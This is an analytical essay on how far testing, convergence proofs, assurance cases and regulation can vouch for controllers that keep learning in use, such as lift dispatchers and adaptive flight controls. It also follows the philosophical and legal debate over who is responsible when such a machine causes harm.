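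Even with many copies of a system running at once, testing can take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

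A simulator running at a million times real speed can complete 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing in about four months. But the result depends on the simulator containing every event that could cause a failure once in a billion hours, and nobody can establish that by running the simulator.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence a failure-free test should give a reasonable observer. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify little confidence about the next million. An observer who wants more confidence needs strong grounds from outside the test, and a proof might seem an obvious source.

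Having several controllers vote on each decision reduces errors less if the controllers tend to make the same mistakes. If three controllers are each wrong once in a million decisions and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in 10¹² decisions. Butler and Finelli pointed out that this independence is very hard to justify for software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Networks that learned in the same simulator, as Crites and Barto's did, may well share mistakes too.

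These results rule out testing only for the most extreme reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety software. Testing to that level takes 30,000 demands without a failure, and the guidance relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability required.

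### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual use and that the system stays the same. Testing the lift in downward traffic gives little information about how it will perform during a week-long conference on the 34th floor, whether or not it learns. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

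Learning in use breaks the second assumption, because the tests were run on an earlier version of the controller. Suppose a frozen lift controller has carried a million passengers in tests without a half-hour wait, so the limit on its failure rate is 3 in a million. An update then changes what the lift does on one trip in 1,000. Only those trips can add failures, since the two versions behave identically on the rest. In the worst case all the changed trips fail, and the limit rises to 1,003 in a million.

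Small changes can therefore quickly weaken the test evidence. To keep the limit below 6 in a million, the update must alter no more than 3 trips in a million. The Atari learners that Schaul and colleagues studied changed their preferred action in 6% to 9% of states at every update. If the rate were 9% and the changes fell at random, about 60% of ten-decision trips would include at least one changed choice.

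Most updates are presumably improvements, so an engineer might appeal to the learner's good record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument. If a method has succeeded in all n trials so far, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 harmless updates, the next one has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, but by the same reasoning the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless is only about 50%.

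Experience with ordinary software suggests that reliability also improves more slowly as testing continues. Programmers fix faults as tests reveal them, so they tend to remove the ones that cause frequent failures first. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini present, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A learner that gets its experience from passengers has a similar problem, because it has few chances to correct its response to a rare situation.

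### Could a convergence proof carry the evidence over?

The conditions of the Q-learning theorem limit how far an update can move each estimate, although the theorem doesn't limit how many trips an update will change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, all values lie between 0 and 100. With a step size of 1/1,000, an update moves one entry by at most 0.1. An action whose estimated value leads by more than 1 therefore stays ahead for at least ten updates, and test evidence about that choice remains valid for that long.

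The protection does not last, because the theorem requires the step sizes to sum to infinity. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an entry can move by as much as 50 between its thousandth and two-thousandth updates. A designer could make the limit permanent by shrinking the steps fast enough that their sum is finite, but the learner might then never reach the true values, however much data it collected.

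A guarantee of monotone improvement, meaning that each new policy is at least as good as the last, would be more useful. A planner has this guarantee if it knows the exact values of its current policy and switches to the greedy choice in each state. Q-learning lacks it because a run of misleading rewards can make its policy worse.

Such a guarantee covers only what the reward measures. Crites and Barto's best controller achieved a mean squared wait of 313, which means that at most about one trip in 10,000 could involve a half-hour wait. If every later version were proven to have a mean square no higher than this, the same limit would apply to them all. To preserve a limit of one in a million, the guarantee would have to cover the frequency of half-hour waits directly.

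A learner that works from samples can guarantee improvement only with some probability. If each update has a one-in-10,000 chance of making the policy worse, the chance that at least one of 1,000 updates does so can approach 10%. Reducing the risk requires more data before each update. If the concern is a rare failure, each update needs about as much data as a new test.

Testing each version before release avoids the need for such a proof. The lift could gather data by day, train a candidate policy in the background and test it overnight in a simulator, while passengers ride under the old one. Testing a new candidate every night for a year gives a bad one more chances to pass. To keep the total risk at 5%, each test must be stricter, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 8.9. For a limit of one in a million, that means simulating 8.9 million passengers a night. This would have taken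 Crites and Barto's computer almost 19 hours, but a modern one could easily do it overnight.

### Searching for rare failures

Random tests mostly cover ordinary situations. Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since five values for each of ten parameters already require nearly 10 million runs. A directed search program uses the results so far to choose tests that the controller is more likely to fail.

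*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes a NASA tool called RASCLE, which explores combinations of flight conditions and learning parameters in a simulator. It moves in the direction in which stability falls fastest, so it needs fewer runs to find a region where the aircraft becomes unstable. Another NASA method runs a selection of combinations, then uses machine learning to identify the parameter ranges that go with poor results.

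For the earlier plant with a lagging motor, a one-hour test with a constant push of 0.1 would have revealed nothing wrong, but a search that increased the push to 1 would have revealed the instability in about three minutes.

A search produces examples of failure but does not measure how often failures occur. For example, Wang and colleagues' opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, but ordinary players would rarely create the same positions, so this rate is not an estimate of how often KataGo would lose to them.

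Engineers can sometimes turn search results into a failure rate if they know how common the dangerous conditions are. Suppose a lift strands somebody on 20% of the days when a conference coincides with a broken car, and never otherwise. If the two coincide on one day in 10,000, the overall rate is 0.2/10,000, or one day in 50,000. A few hundred simulated days of conferences and breakdowns are enough to estimate the 20%, whereas random testing would take 50,000 days on average to produce one failure. The overall rate is accurate only if the one-in-10,000 figure is, and Cheng's work on highway driving showed how inaccurate models of rare events can be.

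A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist, as new attacks on the repaired KataGo demonstrated. For a controller that learns in use, the search must also cover the histories that might shape its policy, which far outnumber flight conditions.

### Assurance cases

Engineers rarely rely on one kind of evidence. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

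Writing out the claims for a lift makes it easier to see where a convergence proof belongs:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The estimated values will approach the true ones | Convergence proof, with evidence that its conditions hold |
| They will be accurate to within 0.5 after a stated amount of data | Finite-sample guarantee |
| The version now in use strands fewer than one passenger in a million | Tests of that version |
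| A car will reach every caller within half an hour | Analysis of the shield, with measurements of the cars' speed and stops |

The convergence proof directly supports only the first claim. It could help indirectly with the third by giving the designer a reason to expect longer training to produce a better candidate, but the candidate would still need testing.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for doubtful assumptions cautiously, by treating the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. Suppose the engineers are 99% confident that the building's traffic meets a theorem's conditions. The theorem alone then cannot justify more than 99% confidence in anything that follows from it, however rigorous the proof. This would be ample for a claim about average waits but far too little for a claim about one failure in a billion hours. They also point out that a system whose proof is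 found to contain an error might fail often or almost never.

Researchers have already worked on safety arguments for adaptive controllers. A project at the University of York set out to review safety cases for adaptive systems and outline a general approach for NASA. AMLAS-RL, a method from 2025, adapts an existing template for machine-learning safety arguments to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything. A convergence proof could support a claim that the vehicle's training method is sound, but a claim that the vehicle will avoid collisions requires evidence about the trained policy.

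### What NASA and the FAA found

In 2008 Jacklin reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never certified a truly adaptive flight controller for use in the national airspace. Airliners used gain scheduling, a more limited method in which engineers calculate controller settings for many flight conditions in advance and the computer looks up the right ones in flight. Each group of settings is fixed, so engineers can test it. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study for the FAA by NASA and the engineering company Honeywell, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues still found no adaptive systems in civil aviation. The study was research and not FAA policy.

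Both studies found that learning makes it difficult even to write a test. A tester needs to know the correct output, but an adaptive controller's correct output depends on what it has learned so far. Inspecting the network's weights may not help, because many different sets of weights can do the job equally well. The learned parameters can also take infinitely many values. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of testing was "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

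They therefore gave proofs a definite role. The first of their five safety objectives is that the adaptive algorithm be stable and converge, and they list proofs among the techniques for meeting it. They also ask the developer to:

- state the proof's assumptions and check that they are valid,
- set limits on what the controller may learn and a maximum time for convergence,
- build monitors that detect in flight when an assumption or limit fails,
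- specify how the system will recover.

The maximum time matters most here, because an asymptotic guarantee cannot provide it. Existing airworthiness rules also concern the transient, requiring certain short oscillations of an aircraft to be "heavily damped", which typically means they become negligible within one cycle. A proof that an oscillation eventually disappears does not show that it will do so that quickly.

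The other objectives cover operation. Monitors must confirm that the algorithm remains stable, the algorithm must take control only when appropriate, and switching it on or off must not disturb the aircraft. It also must not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution when the signals are uninformative. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest letting it learn only when there is useful information, much as Åström had proposed in response to Rohrs's example.

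Jacklin was more doubtful about proofs. He accepted the mathematics of Lyapunov's method but noted that it guarantees eventual stability without guaranteeing how fast the controller learns. The proof also depends on a model of the aircraft, and damage, one of the main reasons for wanting an adaptive controller, can make that model wrong. He thought such proofs might never provide the assurance certification requires, and expected detailed simulation to play a larger part. He added that few certification officials could follow the proofs.

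The two positions are largely compatible. Simulation can measure the transient, which an asymptotic proof cannot, but only in chosen cases, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many learned states. Neither is enough if the aircraft falls outside the model, so both studies recommend monitors. Jacklin also suggested giving the controller a more limited task. He described an autopilot, certified as a pilot's aid, that could level the wings from a steep bank when the pilot pressed a button.

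If a learned parameter leaves its permitted range, a monitor can replace it with a fixed value from the middle of the range, but Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the sudden jump might itself upset the aircraft. They recommend fading smoothly between controllers. They also list tools that did not yet exist, including a way to group learned states so that testing one would cover many, and a measure of how much of the learned range a set of tests had covered. Two years later, Nguyen (2018) still listed certification gaps in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

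### Rules for systems that learn in use

Aviation guidance distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls them "learned" and "learning" systems. Wilkinson and colleagues had already advised that developers of learned systems should show that they have disabled learning, so that the system cannot start adapting by accident. They thought a network that stays fixed in service raises much the same safety concerns as any other fixed design.

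The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules on AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, and invited comments for ten weeks.

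EASA (2026) drew up questions that regulators might put to developers, for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The questions include whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the developer will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. None of them is about whether a learning algorithm converges. A convergence proof might still form part of an answer, but the rest would have to come from monitoring the system in service.

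US medical-device law lets a manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and how they may affect safety. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan can include automatic updates. This resembles the lift that tests each candidate overnight, because the regulator approves a procedure and its pass mark without knowing what the next version will do.

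The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, but changes the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into later learning. A convergence proof could help document where the learning is heading, but to specify the permitted changes, a provider would also need limits on what the system may do along the way.

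The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring a guarantee that holds at every moment. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A barrier function or shield could help a manufacturer meet this requirement from the first day, but a proof of eventual convergence could not.

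These rules are mainly about physical safety and other serious harms. The strictest of them would probably not apply to a program that only decides which lift call to answer first, while separate equipment controls the brakes and doors. A half-hour limit on waits would then have to come from the contract between the building's owner and the lift manufacturer.

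## Who answers for a single harmful action

If the building's owner and the lift manufacturer anticipated a half-hour wait, their contract can settle who pays for it. Matthias was concerned with harms that nobody could have predicted. He argued that when a learning machine causes such a harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, and he called this the responsibility gap.

### From prediction to responsibility

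The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has control over it.
2. Control requires knowing what the machine will do in the situation, and being able to choose a different course in the light of that knowledge.
3. Nobody knows what a machine that learns in use will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore nobody has control over what such a machine does, and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for it.

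The first premise is the control condition. Matthias explained how control normally passes from maker to user. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it can decide how to act and takes over the responsibility. For simple products, common knowledge can serve as the manual. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect that. No manual can list what a lift will do if it keeps learning, so the owner never gains this control, and Matthias thought the manufacturer loses it too.

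The third premise is false for many frozen policies, since an engineer can compute what they do in any given state. It is much more plausible for a lift that learns from its passengers, so most of the debate is about the other two premises.

Matthias conceded that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. He also granted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but called this "a different point". Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

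### Liability without blame

Marino and Tamburrini argued that the control condition applies only to moral blame. The law has long made people pay for harm they did not control. Parents can be liable for what their children do, owners for their pets, and employers for their workers. Producers can be liable because they expect to profit, on the principle that whoever takes the benefits of an activity should also bear its burdens.

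On this view, society has to decide which kinds of harm to tolerate and how to share the cost. Neither decision requires predicting individual actions. An insurer that expects 1,000 lifts to produce 20 claims a year, averaging €10,000 each, can charge €200 per lift plus expenses without knowing which lifts will fail.

Producers are a closer parallel than the parents whom Marino and Tamburrini describe, because producers can be liable without any fault. The parents are at fault because they could have provided adequate education, care or supervision and did not. But Matthias was writing about both moral and legal responsibility. The reply refutes his conclusion about the law but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

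### Kinds of error and single errors

Control probably does not require prediction, even where blame is concerned. An electrician who fits a fuse controls the danger from a power surge without knowing when one will come. Similarly, a timer that reserves a car after 28 minutes can prevent half-hour waits whatever the lift has learned. A manufacturer can therefore avert many things it cannot predict, although Matthias wrote that it could not have "predicted or averted" the executive's wait.

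A manufacturer can foresee a kind of error without being able to foresee a particular instance of it. Suppose it has 1,000 lifts in service, each carrying 1,000 passengers a day, and one trip in 100 million involves a half-hour wait. The lifts make 365 million trips a year, so the manufacturer should expect between three and four such waits. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 97%, but nobody could predict which passenger will be affected.

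*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) makes a similar point about military robots. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considered whether designers, programmers or commanding officers could answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* opposes the view that nobody can. It argues that the programmer controls when and how the weapon learns and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which seems to mean its general pattern of behaviour rather than a particular act.

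Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, provide a useful vocabulary for such patterns by analysing reinforcement learners in terms of dispositions, properties that a thing has because of how it would behave under certain conditions. A vase is fragile even if it never breaks. A disposition is strong if the behaviour is very likely under those conditions, and robust if it occurs under a wide range of them. A dog that always sits for its owner but ignores everybody else has a strong disposition to sit, though not a robust one. People often rely on knowledge of dispositions without predicting single events, for example when they trust a lift's stated load capacity.

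Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish habits, which repeat much the same behaviour, from skills, which adapt to new circumstances. They think simpler reinforcement learners have something closer to habits. These learners can be very reliable in conditions like those of their training but fail in slightly different ones, often where a person would have no trouble, so their failures are hard to anticipate by analogy with human mistakes.

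Engineers can still test for both strength and robustness, as Crites and Barto did when they ran their controllers in two-way traffic. A manufacturer who saw the long waits in that test and still sold the lift for two-way traffic could not claim that the waits were unforeseeable.

The kind of error must be specific, however. Every manufacturer knows that something may go wrong, but that knowledge is too vague to justify blame. A manufacturer who knows that a lift car may keep passing a waiting passenger could add a timer, but one who knows only that the lift may behave unexpectedly can do little except not sell it. The responsibility gap is most plausible for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, because even a careful manufacturer would not have known which precaution to take.

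### What a maker knows from each guarantee

A maker's guarantees affect what others can reasonably blame the maker for:

| Evidence | What the maker knows | Possible grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic guarantee | Estimates will approach the true values, but errors may continue for an unknown time | Exposing people to those errors without limiting the harm |
| Finite-sample guarantee | Errors will probably be rare, or losses small, after a stated amount of data | Ignoring how serious the remaining errors could be |
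| Bound that holds at every moment | A particular harm cannot occur while the assumptions hold | Failing to check the assumptions |
| Test record | The tested version probably fails less often than a stated rate | Relying on the record after an update or in new conditions |

A convergence proof can weaken the maker's defence. If the proof requires endless exploration and the machine explores while serving people, the maker has notice that it will keep taking actions that look inferior. The maker cannot then claim that such an action was unforeseeable.

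Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Suppose the maker had a proof like Watkins and Dayan's, and the robot learned only in people's homes. If the robot's recorded state includes whether a child is nearby, the theorem holds only if the robot tries galloping near children infinitely often. If the state leaves this out, the robot cannot learn to behave differently when a child is there. Either way, the maker had reason to expect galloping near children. A rule against galloping near people would have removed the danger, if the robot could detect people.

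With a finite-sample guarantee, the maker also knows roughly how many errors to expect. At the rate of decisions in Crites and Barto's simulation, a limit of one error per thousand decisions allows about six errors in a ten-hour day. Marino and Tamburrini's objection that rare errors may be disastrous therefore bears on blame as well as prediction. A maker who knows errors will happen but has not examined how bad they could be has skipped an obvious step.

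A bound that holds at every moment makes it much easier to find out who is responsible. If a passenger waits half an hour despite the timer, then either an assumption failed or somebody made a mistake in the proof or the equipment. Perhaps the owner took a car out of service against the manual's instructions, or the manufacturer measured the cars' speed wrongly. The bound also restores some of what Matthias thought learning had taken away. Although the manual cannot list everything the lift will do, it can state something the lift will not do and the conditions this depends on.

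A failure after a clean test record should be less surprising than it may seem. A million independent trips without a half-hour wait are still compatible with a rate of about three such waits per million trips. For a manufacturer whose lifts carry a million passengers a day, that would mean about three such waits every day.

A maker with no proofs or tests should not escape blame by knowing less, because blaming makers only for what they knew would give them a reason to avoid finding out. It is fairer to judge them by what they could have discovered with reasonable effort. For the lift, this includes anything a night of simulation would have revealed.

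### What remains of the gap

If the maker has taken every reasonable precaution and described the remaining risks honestly, and the machine still hurts someone, nobody seems to deserve blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a reply by Simpson and Müller, who compare such cases to the collapse of a well-built bridge. People accept that nobody is to blame for some collapses, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same for learning machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and its distribution is fair to each person.

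Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. They object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, whereas people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI. They also worry that "as low as technology allows" would let engineers decide when engineers are to blame. This seems right for the lift, since a passenger and a manufacturer might disagree about whether a long wait once a year is acceptable.

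They distinguish four gaps, which can arise in systems that do not learn as well:

- A culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain their decisions to those affected, such as a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI.
- A public accountability gap, where officials cannot explain their decisions to the public.
- An active responsibility gap, where designers or users are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

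Matthias was describing a culpability gap. Paying the executive would not close any of the four gaps, and could widen the last if the manufacturer began to treat compensation as a routine expense. Finding out why the cars passed the 34th floor would help with accountability, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that an explanation found afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

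They also argue that unpredictability can be a reason for blame. In their view, a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, may be culpable for that decision. This is a strong answer to Matthias where the maker had a safer alternative. Crites and Barto's frozen controller beat the best conventional one by only 0.4 seconds on the average wait, so a manufacturer would need a better reason than that gain to let a lift learn by trial and error while carrying passengers.

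Danaher identified a further problem in 2016 that he called the retribution gap. People who suffer harm often want someone to deserve punishment for it, but the machine and a careful manufacturer may both be unsuitable targets. Insurance does not satisfy this wish, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat his warning that people may look for a scapegoat. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* takes a more favourable view of some gaps, because leaving a choice to a machine may spare a person the burden of making it when every option would wrong somebody. That defence does not help the lift's manufacturer, because using a timer would not have wronged anyone.

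Other philosophers look for forms of responsibility that don't require blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that responsibility is abundant. He says people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. They owe the victim an explanation of what they did and why, even if they took every care and could not have foreseen the particular outcome.

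Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss this as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, and Kiener concludes that he owes the family an answer. Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner are both answerable.

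This account fits the distinction between kinds and instances well, because the duty concerns a kind of harm. It gives the executive a right to an explanation from the manufacturer, and perhaps from the building's owner too. But the lorry driver can fully meet his duty by explaining that he did his best, so Kiener has not shown that anyone deserves punishment. It may also be harder to get an answer from anyone when many people are answerable, and Kiener accepts that this is difficult to deal with in practice.

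Some critics reject the usual framing of the problem. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of knowledge and control a "red herring", because research on human thinking shows that people often fail to meet them too. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI creates no gap. An AIhub essay objects to calling a machine's independence "moral agency", because the term makes it easier for people to deflect responsibility.

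The machine itself is not yet a plausible candidate for responsibility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that a future reinforcement learner could be responsible in a basic sense if it understood the reasons for its actions, could explain them, and could correct itself in response to criticism. They leave open whether learners can meet these conditions, and note that moral responsibility would also require sensitivity to moral reasons. A lift that only adjusts estimates of squared waiting times falls far short of these conditions.

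### European law on products that keep learning

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

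The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) says that courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether a product is defective. Its introductory recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the rules, state that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. The recitals also go further than his footnote about advertising the dangers, because a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

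Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and the recitals mention machine-learning algorithms in this context. "Control" has a different meaning here than in Matthias's argument. A manufacturer who can supply software updates has control of the product, whether or not anyone can predict what it will do. Giving up the ability to send updates might not help the manufacturer much, since a claimant could argue that an algorithm without adequate limits was defective from the start.

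A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which can extend long after the sale. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular types of product if this serves the public interest.

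How much this defence protects the maker of a learning machine depends on what counts as the defect. Nobody could have discovered that AIBO would gallop into a particular child on a particular afternoon, but any competent engineer could have discovered that nothing stopped it from galloping near children. The missing safeguard fits the European Union's wording better, because a defect is a lack of safety in the product, not a single event. Courts have not yet settled the point under the new rules.

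The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the rules make this easier for complex products. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. A court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the European Union's recitals, the claimant can show that the difficulty is excessive without explaining how an AI system works. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, and a test of the version in use would be better evidence for this than a proof that the system's estimates will eventually be right.

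Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market or entered service. But according to the recitals, a machine that substantially modifies itself by learning counts as a new product from the time of the change, which starts a new ten-year period. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for much longer for a lift that keeps learning than for one that doesn't.

The executive on the 34th floor could not claim under these rules, which cover death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of a missed meeting. The executive would have to rely on a contract or other national law. The child injured by the robot dog could claim. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people with fault-based claims, but AIhub reports that it has been withdrawn.

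### Negligence and defects in the United States

In US product liability law, which is mostly state law, a negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a device that stops a robot dog from galloping near people costs $5, and without it one robot in 10,000 causes an injury costing $100,000. The expected harm is $10 per robot, so leaving the device out is negligent by this test. The calculation requires knowing how often a kind of accident happens and how severe it is, but not who will be hurt.

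American courts also generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo's concern that traditional assumptions about foreseeability may not fit machines whose behaviour emerges unpredictably. This is a real difficulty for harms that nobody had imagined, but much less of one for exploratory actions that the maker's own proof requires.

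Claimants can also argue that a product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, so a lift that learns as its designers intended doesn't have one. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, while others require the product to be as safe as consumers expect. A frozen policy or a shield could be that alternative design. The executive's claim would probably fail here too, because American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss in such cases.

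In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Florida in August 2025 assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction, killing a woman beside a parked vehicle and seriously injuring her companion. The claimants argued that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

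The claimants' case was about a familiar kind of failure, in which drivers trust the system too much and stop watching the road, so they did not have to show that Tesla could have predicted this crash. Unlike Matthias's lift, which learns from its passengers, Autopilot did not learn from its own driving, so the jury did not have to consider whether a maker should have foreseen what its product would learn after the sale.
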